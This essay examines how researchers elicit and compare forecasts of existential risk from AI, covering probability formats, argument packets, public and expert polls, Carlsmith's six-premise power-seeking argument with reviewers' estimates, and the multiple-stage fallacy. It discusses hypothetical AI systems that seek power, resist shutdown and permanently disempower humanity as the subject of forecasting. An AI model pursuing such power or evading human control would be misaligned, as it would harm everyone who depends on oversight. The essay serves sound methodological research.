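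The format of a probability can by itself mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against making people compare risks written as 1 in X, because some think a larger X means a larger risk and read 1 in 700 as more likely than 1 in 500. A few of the respondents who entered an enormous X may therefore have meant a high risk when the organisers recorded a low one.

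The experiment shows that the public's median is worth very little as an estimate of extinction risk, because a change in presentation can move it almost anywhere. No experts took part, so it does not show that their medians are equally fragile. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, because most had already thought about the subject, and on superforecasters, because they are more used to working with probabilities. A critic accepted both points but replied that the effect on experts could still be large. If the new wording cut their estimates by a factor of 10,000, far less than it cut the public's, 3% would become 0.0003%.

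Nobody has run the test on people who have argued about a risk for years, though it seems unlikely that they would move that far. Karger says in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. Without results from that test, it is safer to keep earlier forecasts out of the packet, at least until participants have given their own.

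### A balanced packet for one question

Suppose researchers want forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, using the tournament's definition. They start with a fact sheet of about 600 words. It gives the definition, a date, and only those facts about current AI systems that both sides accept, and it leaves out probabilities.

The arguments follow in matched pairs, each on one point of dispute. Three pairs might look like this:

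| Point of dispute | Concerned reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Scaling up current methods will produce sufficiently advanced AI well before 2100 | Current methods will stall without fundamental breakthroughs |
| Control | Developers will miss harmful goals, and competition will weaken regulation | People will see the danger and keep AI away from critical systems |
| Reach | An engineered pathogen could spread without anyone having to deliver it | Remote groups would survive, and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down |

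Six 800-word readings and the fact sheet come to 5,400 words, which takes a little over 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Gates and Burns asked for about three and a half hours. The two texts in a pair should also match in technical level and in the kind of evidence they use. If the concerned text on control cites experiments and the sceptical one offers only an analogy, readers will be comparing how well the texts were researched. The researchers leave out the authors' names.

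Two or three people who hold each view approve the texts for their own side. They can correct factual errors in the other side's texts but cannot veto its arguments. Their approval guards against straw men, but they may approve texts that appeal only to people who already agree, so the researchers also ask a few outsiders to read each text and restate its argument. If the outsiders can't, that side rewrites the text.

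The reading order has to be random. Shuffling the three pairs, and the two texts within each pair, gives 48 possible orders, which is too many to compare with a small group of readers. A simpler method is to flip a coin for each reader to decide which side goes first in every pair. Suppose 80 forecasters take part, 40 in each group, and both groups start with a median of 1%. After reading, the median is still 1% in the group that read the concerned texts first, but 2% in the group that read the sceptical texts first. The text read second in each pair seems to have carried extra weight, although with only 40 people per group, the researchers would need to check whether chance could easily produce the gap. If they had used one fixed order, they would have found either no effect or a doubling, depending on the order.

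Readers give their first estimate after the fact sheet and their second after the last pair. The first estimate may anchor the second, since people may not like to contradict a number they wrote down half an hour earlier. To test for this, another 40 readers can skip the first estimate and answer only at the end. If their median matches the median of the other readers' second estimates, the first estimate probably had little anchoring effect.

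The researchers show the earlier forecasts only at this point, and then invite a third estimate. They should give every figure over the same denominator, so that 5% becomes 50,000 in a million and 0.05% becomes 500 in a million, and include the percentage too, because *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests using more than one format. Any change in the estimates at this stage mixes anchoring with sensible deference to other people's judgement, but it would still give an upper limit on how much the list influenced these particular readers, which the 2022 tournament could not provide.

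Readers may also take equal space as a sign that informed opinion is evenly divided, which is not true on some questions. For example, a packet that gave half its pages to the view that asteroids pose no danger would mislead people about asteroids. The fact sheet should therefore explain that the packet gives each side equal space so that readers can judge the arguments, and that the number of pages does not reflect how many experts hold each view.

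## Measuring how people respond to an argument

Researchers can measure an argument's effect on readers in three ways. They can ask how compelling readers found it, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. They can ask for a probability before and after the reading. Or they can ask for a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. These measures can conflict. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), a poll of the American public, one person rated an argument for AI risk 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability of disaster from 26% to zero.

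### Ratings

Ratings are easy to collect, but they depend on what readers think they are rating. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey in which AI researchers read an excerpt from Stuart Russell, who argues that an advanced AI system will do exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. The researchers then said whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem now, and how hard the problem is. About 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

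The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) repeated the questions. 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. A single rating of how compelling they found the argument would have combined their views on the problem's importance, its difficulty and the value of working on it now.

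Ratings can also rank arguments in the wrong order. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitudes, and concluded that such judgements help in designing campaigns. But a correlation across readers does not show which message works better. Suppose three people read text A, rate it 2, 3 and 4, and change their probabilities by 0, +1 and +2 points. Three others read text B, rate it 3, 4 and 5, and change theirs by −1, 0 and +1 points. Across the six readers, ratings and changes have a correlation of 0.45. Yet text B has the higher average rating, while its average change is zero, compared with +1 point for text A.

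### Likelihood ratios and double counting

Changes in probability are closer to what a forecaster needs, and Bayes' rule gives the size they should have. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and reads three independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so her odds become 8 to 49 and her probability 8/57, or about 14%. If two of the three were instead the same argument reworded, she should count that argument once. The combined ratio would then be 4 and her probability 4/53, or about 7.5%, so counting the repeated argument twice would nearly double her forecast.

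Longer lists make this worse. A reader who started at 2%, gave each of AI Impacts' ten arguments a ratio of 2 and treated them as independent would finish at about 95%, even though the arguments often share evidence.

Most overlaps are partial, so the reader has to judge how much each new argument adds to the ones already counted. If the second of the forecaster's three arguments repeats much of the first, the second argument's ratio might fall from 2 to 1.3. The combined ratio would then be 5.2, and her answer would be about 9.6%.

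Odds also allow a fair comparison between readers who start with different probabilities. A ratio of 2 moves one person from 2% to 3.9% and another from 50% to 66.7%. The second person moves almost nine times as far in percentage points, but both found the argument equally strong. Researchers can calculate the ratio from before-and-after probabilities by converting them to odds and dividing the later odds by the earlier ones. For example, a move from 10% to 15% implies a ratio of about 1.6.

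If an argument doesn't change a reader's forecast, the implied likelihood ratio is 1, but the reason is unclear. The reader may reject the argument, or may have heard it years ago and already included it in their forecast. Asking directly for a likelihood ratio separates these two cases, because a reader can still rate a familiar argument as strong. However, few people have practice with the question, and it is odd to ask about an argument that contains no new facts, because readers have to judge how much easier it would be to make such a good case if the claim were true than if it were false.

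### AI Impacts' polls of the public

Grace and Young collected ratings and changes in probability, but not likelihood ratios, from about 570 people in four polls. The main poll had 500 participants. Each person first gave the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read either one of ten arguments for AI risk or a control text. They said whether they understood it, what they thought of it, and how compelling it was on a scale from 1 to 5, then gave their probability again.

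In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and people were much more likely to lower their probabilities than to raise them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their probabilities, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. AI Impacts omitted the counterarguments from the second and fourth polls, and probabilities rose overall. Grace and Young give no separate result for the third poll.

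If people were equally likely to move either way, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would come up about once in 80 polls, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the people who saw counterarguments and those who didn't took part in different polls, which may have differed in other ways. One reader found it embarrassing for humans that counterarguments could reverse the effect, and suggested adding a response to each counterargument. But people may have been reasonable to react this way, because someone who reads a short argument followed by unanswered counterarguments has some reason to think the counterarguments are right.

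In the main poll, without counterarguments, 20% of people moved up, 15% moved down and 65% gave the same answer. With 500 people, that is roughly 100 up and 75 down, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The average probability rose by about 1.3%, presumably in percentage points. For someone at the poll's average of 24%, that rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which is close to no effect.

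The answer format made more difference than that. People answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers far more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users started with much lower probabilities. Young thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Button users also changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. This surprised Grace, because it takes a bigger shift to reach a different button.

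The control text argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but participants were told it was an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from the bottom at raising probabilities but third from the top for being compelling. All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3. Grace and Young took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise. In the comments under *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a reader offered a kinder explanation, that the text is a good argument about music and people rated it as one. That fits the results well, since the text did badly only on the question that specified a conclusion.

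The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes going out of control, such as people with conflicting values gaining more power, or new technology making catastrophic weapons possible. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents came next. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective, even though advocates often use it in public. One commenter noted that the text of this argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, while the median participant had started at 11%. A participant who trusted the experts should therefore have lowered their forecast. The same text could raise the forecast of someone who started at 1%.

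The ranking is shaky, partly because the samples were small. If the texts had equal numbers of readers, about 45 people read each one and about 16 of them changed their answer. Grace and Young describe the project as "small and scrappy" and say it involved no careful analysis or error checking. They published the data so that others could do better.

### A survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested arguments on people who know machine learning. Its author, Severin Field, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

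Respondents rated how much they agreed with nine statements. Field used Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts and then turned the nine most common into these statements. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
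| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
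| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field treats the 77% in the first row as a consensus, but it is a weak one. Since 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The safety researchers answered very differently from everyone else on several rows, but there were very few of them. All nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered.

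Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The share who had at most heard the name was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem. Results were similar for specialist machine learning terms. For empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, the share was 43%.

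Respondents then read a randomly assigned text and rated the nine statements again. One text was by Russell, one was Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technology, and one came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future. The fourth, a control, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. The written comments were more informative. One reader objected that, if trends could simply continue, transistors following Moore's law would eventually be smaller than the Planck length.

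### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

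That correlation is fairly weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion, and self-selection could produce it even if knowledge had no effect on opinion. People who worry about AI read about it, and some go on to work in AI safety, where they learn the vocabulary. A few safety researchers who are far from everyone else in both vocabulary and opinion could produce much of the correlation. Recalculating it without them would test this.

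Knowing a term is also different from knowing the argument it names. Half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, but only 37% knew more than the name of instrumental convergence, so some evidently had the idea without being familiar with the term.

The larger 2023 survey has the same ambiguity. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns that people may think about the subject because it already concerns them. One of its tables shows a much bigger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The 71% looks like a misprint, because only 38% of all respondents put that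 chance at 10% or more, and both groups' median for it was 5%. If the 71% and the 41% printed above it were swapped, the numbers fit and the real gap is 41% against 34%.

Data from the 2022 forecasting tournament suggest the opposite. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did so most accurately tended to forecast less risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Understanding opponents' arguments may make people less worried, but this result is only weak evidence that sceptics understand the debate better. A forecaster who assumes that everyone agrees with them will predict well if their own forecast is near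 the median, and badly if it is 30%.

The most direct test is to give randomly chosen people the information they lack and see whether they become more worried. Field's reading experiment did this on a small scale, using texts that took less than five minutes to read, and found no clear effect. This result gives no support to the claim that ignorance is the main reason some people are less worried, though it doesn't rule out an effect from longer exposure.

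### Before and after a public event

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied people who attended an event of about an hour on the argument. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At the event, held at Harvard University in March 2026, he spoke for 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions for 13 minutes. One counterargument resembled Alex Turner's point that language models understand people well.

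About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The changes depended heavily on how much people said they had heard about the subject before.

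| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Bayes' rule would predict most of this pattern, because people who have already taken an argument into account have no reason to change their estimates when they hear it again. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for it weak. Before the event, familiarity did not correlate significantly with people's estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar were more worried, the opposite of what Field found. But nearly everyone there had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, so the audience was unlikely to include many people who were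 sceptical because they knew little about the subject.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up. The ratio compares how probable that result is if each person had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, which exactly matches the observed share, with how probable it is if up and down were equally likely. It is good evidence that the movement was not random, but it does not measure the strength of Soares's case. The rise in the mean from 50.5% to 56.9% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for the case itself.

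Even the 1.3 may not be due to the arguments. The study had no control group, and people answered the same questions straight after hearing a speaker argue for one side. Kestin and Soares accept that this may have created pressure to give higher numbers. They asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just learned a lot might underestimate how much they had known before. This would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts. They also did not follow people up later, and one of the two authors was the speaker whose effect they were measuring.

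People's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the sharpest increase among newcomers. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but we would equally expect a persuasive speaker to have this effect, whether or not he is right.

### Designing an argument survey

A better survey would fix these problems with a control text, random assignment, one answer format and a delayed follow-up. Suppose researchers want to test two arguments for AI risk, A and B, and suspect that B partly restates A. They recruit 800 forecasters and randomly assign 200 to each of four groups. One group reads A and a control text, one reads B and a control text, one reads both arguments, and one reads two control texts. The control texts have the same length and introduction as the arguments but are irrelevant to the risk, like AI Impacts'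 text about music. Everyone types a probability into the same kind of box before and after reading.

Suppose every group starts with a median of 2%. The group that read only control texts finishes at 2.2%, perhaps because the question itself made people think about disaster. The groups that read only A or only B finish at 4.3%, so each argument doubled the odds relative to the control group. If A and B are independent, the group that read both should finish at about 8.3%, with four times the control group's odds. If that group also finishes at 4.3%, the second argument added nothing, and multiplying the two odds ratios would count the same argument twice.

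Studies of this kind need at least about 200 people per group. With that many, researchers have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 20% of readers give a higher answer after an argument and 10% do after a control text. Testing all eleven AI Impacts texts this way would take about 2,200 people.

The researchers should also ask participants before the reading what they have already heard. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI change belief in conspiracy theories, includes two questions that would adapt well, one on whether people have heard many arguments against their belief and one on whether they have discussed it with people who disagreed. The answers would help distinguish forecasters who reject an argument from those who had already factored it into their forecasts.

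About a month later, the researchers ask everyone for a probability again, in the same format and without the texts. A second number avoids relying on people's memory of their earlier opinions, which is poor. Gates's follow-up relied on that memory, because it asked interviewees whether the conversation had changed their beliefs. The argument has had a lasting effect if the readers of A are still near 4.3% and the control group is still near 2.2%, but not if both groups are back at 2%.

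## Comparing arguments by premises and counterarguments

Readers' probabilities before and after seeing an argument show how much it changes their estimates, but not which step they reject. To find that step, researchers can split the argument into premises and ask for a probability on each, or they can draw it as a graph of reasons and counterarguments and calculate how well supported the conclusion is.

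### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a good example of splitting, because many people have assigned their own probabilities to its premises. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. The conclusion is that they will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

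Readers give each premise after the first a probability conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
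| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final product is Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5%. The running product also shows that he thought a trillion-dollar failure (13.5%) was more than twice as likely as a permanent loss of human control.

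Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, and a reader can dispute them. His 20% doubt about incentives mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the work without any planning. He gives alignment difficulty only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and partly because a system would need a rather specific set of motives to hide its faults until deployment. On disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control.

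*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a list of claims similar to Carlsmith's, but separates the claim that capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones from the claim that such systems will seek power to achieve them. Someone who expects conflicting goals to be common but power-seeking to be rare can record those opinions separately on this list, whereas on Carlsmith's they have to combine them into a single number for alignment difficulty.

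### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, invited outside reviews of the report and published twelve of them. It also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the questions to 21 superforecasters. They answered alone, discussed the questions as a team, and last updated their answers in May 2023. The table gives the superforecasters' medians, Carlsmith's original figures and the answers of eleven reviewers, ordered by overall probability. It omits the twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares, who used a shorter version of the argument.

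| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
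| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
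| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Dividing one forecaster's probability for each premise by another's shows which premise contributes most to their disagreement. It is the one with the largest ratio, because the ratios multiply to give the ratio between the products of the two forecasters' premise probabilities.

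The product of Carlsmith's premise probabilities is about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' medians, but the superforecasters were more worried than he was on the first three premises. After four premises, the two products are close, at 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. Nearly all of the gap comes from the last two premises, where Carlsmith's probability is eight times theirs for disempowerment and 2.4 times theirs for catastrophe. So they roughly agree on the chance that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage, but disagree about whether people would then regain control. That fits the 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters were closer on when advanced AI would arrive than on what would follow.

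The last premise, that losing power to AI systems would ruin the future, depends partly on what one values, and Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. If they had accepted his 95%, the product of their probabilities would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%, still only a tenth of his. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen rather than how bad it would be.

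Several premises together explain the differences among the invited reviewers. Kokotajlo's product is 84 times Aschenbrenner's, with ratios of 4.8 on disempowerment, 3.1 on timelines, about 2 on both catastrophe and alignment difficulty, and less on the rest. Thorstad's very low product is easier to explain, because his 0.1% for alignment difficulty is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure and his 0.5% for disempowerment is 80 times lower. He wanted a better positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent.

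Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but very dangerous if they came. The engineer thought they were very likely, but expected people to learn from early failures how to prevent serious ones. If someone built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's other answers would imply a risk of about 17%, while the engineer's would imply 2.5%.

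These comparisons rest on loosely worded questions. Carlsmith says he did not define the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and the anonymous computer scientist may have misread the premise about catastrophe. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070, but gave artificial general intelligence a 40% chance by the same date. The definitions differ, so the two answers could both be right, though Carlsmith wondered whether the difference was large enough to justify the gap. The numbers also date from 2021 to 2023, so they show past opinion, which matters most for the timelines column.

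### Why multiplied medians mislead

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the individual premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. These two figures can differ even if no forecaster made a mistake.

Suppose three forecasters consider an argument with three premises. Each gives 90% to two premises and 10% to the other, but each doubts a different one. Each forecaster's probabilities multiply to 8.1%. The median for every premise is 90%, however, and those medians multiply to 73%, nine times what any of the forecasters believes. Multiplying medians can also give too low a figure. If each forecaster gives 90% to a different premise and 10% to the other two, each forecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.9%, while the medians multiply to 0.1%.

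The superforecasters' figures look like the second case, though some may have answered the overall question without multiplying. Either way, their row in the table shows the typical answer to each question, which need not match any one person's reasoning. Researchers who want a group total should multiply each person's answers first and then take the median of the products.

### The multi-stage objection

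Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for making almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* discusses three versions of this worry.

One problem with multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the result too much. Someone who is practically certain of every premise but gives each one only 90% will get 73% with three premises, 53% with six and 28% with twelve.

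When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose society is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each of four premises has a 90% chance of being true in a careless society and a 10% chance in a careful one. Each premise on its own then has a 50% chance, and a forecaster who multiplies the four probabilities gets about 6%. The correct answer is about 33%, because once one premise has come true, society is probably careless and the other premises become likely. Two reviewers saw a common cause like this in Carlsmith's argument. Kokotajlo thought that much of the argument's optimism depended on warning shots, meaning early failures bad enough to make people act. Nanda wanted a separate premise for warning shots.

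Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. It keeps the premises about timelines and alignment difficulty, drops the one about incentives, and merges the later premises into one about disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith gave the three premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and he suspected that even this was too low because he had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

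Both sides use only three premises, so the number of premises cannot explain the difference between 5% and 77%. The largest ratio between their estimates, 4.75, is again on what happens after deployment. Soares thinks that an AI system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else just by thinking, for example by designing microscopic machines, and that such abilities may arrive suddenly. He argues that a design that is 90% right does not have 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved from there. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because Soares used his own, broader idea of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's.

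### When safety needs many successes

Soares and Lifland also objected to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, such as Carlsmith's, a catastrophe requires several conditions to be true together. In a disjunctive model, which Soares prefers, any one of several conditions is enough, so safety requires many things to go right.

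The choice matters because avoiding extreme probabilities has opposite effects in the two models. Suppose that preventing catastrophe takes five successes, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of safety is then 33% and the risk is 67%. A forecaster who is really almost certain of each success, but avoids extreme numbers, will overstate the risk here. The same habit might lead them to understate it in Carlsmith's layout.

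Lifland's version of the objection is about the number of developers. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system or group of systems would disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 64%, but a reader who pictures one typical developer will answer 5%. Carlsmith agreed that his report could say more about the need for such a state, but he did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, because that would bring in misuse of AI, unrelated disasters and other matters outside his argument.

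### Carlsmith's replies and the direct question

Carlsmith's general reply is that people who forecast the conclusion in one step can also err, because they may overlook how many things have to happen first. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his 2021 forum post about the report, he wrote that he did not think catastrophes outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Including them would therefore at most roughly double his total. He also doubted that many critics would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to multiplying them. Soares's review supports that doubt, because Soares rejected the probabilities.

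One commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* added that good forecasters often break questions down this way, though the longest chain he remembered using had four steps. He suggested that this helps with geopolitical questions because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and listing the steps lowers their estimates. If people underestimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI, listing the steps would make their forecasts worse.

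Carlsmith rewrote his six-premise argument with three premises, then restated both versions in positive terms so that readers would consider how things could go well. Every version gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe. This agreement is weak evidence, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

For the other check, the superforecasters were asked in their survey whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly for the total, and in which direction. Their overall median of 1% is five times the product of their medians. A gap in this direction would be expected if the multi-stage objection were right, but it could also result from multiplying medians.

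The invited reviewers' estimates are limited evidence on the multi-stage objection, because most reviewers probably calculated their overall risk by multiplying their premise probabilities. Nearly all of their overall figures are within about a percentage point of that product. The exception is Kokotajlo, who had raised the objection himself. His answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Researchers could test the objection by randomly assigning some forecasters to give only a total, some to answer three premises and some to answer six. If the objection is right, the totals should fall as the number of premises rises.

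Even without that experiment, the objection is a good reason to distrust the final probability. When Carlsmith assigned low and high probabilities to his own premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. But the objection is a much weaker reason to stop asking about premises, because if everyone underestimates each step to a similar degree, the ratios between their estimates will still show where they disagree, even though their totals will all be too low.

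### Arguments as a graph

In a chain of premises, counterarguments appear only through their effect on the probabilities. Wallace's reasons for doubting that APS systems will arrive soon, for example, are reflected only in his 10% estimate. Quantitative bipolar argumentation, a method from computer science, represents counterarguments explicitly. Researchers draw each argument as a point, with an arrow to whatever it supports or attacks ("bipolar" refers to these two relations). Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for how acceptable it is on its own. Researchers then apply a rule to calculate a final score for each argument, starting with the outermost arguments and ending with the main claim.

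Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, use a standard rule called DF-QuAD. It first combines all the supporters of a claim into one number, S, and all the attackers into another, A. For scores v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ, the formula is:

combined score = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

If there are no supporters or no attackers, that side's score is 0. The rule then moves the base score of the claim up or down:

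- if S is greater than A, final score = base + (1 − base) × (S − A)
- otherwise, final score = base − base × (A − S)

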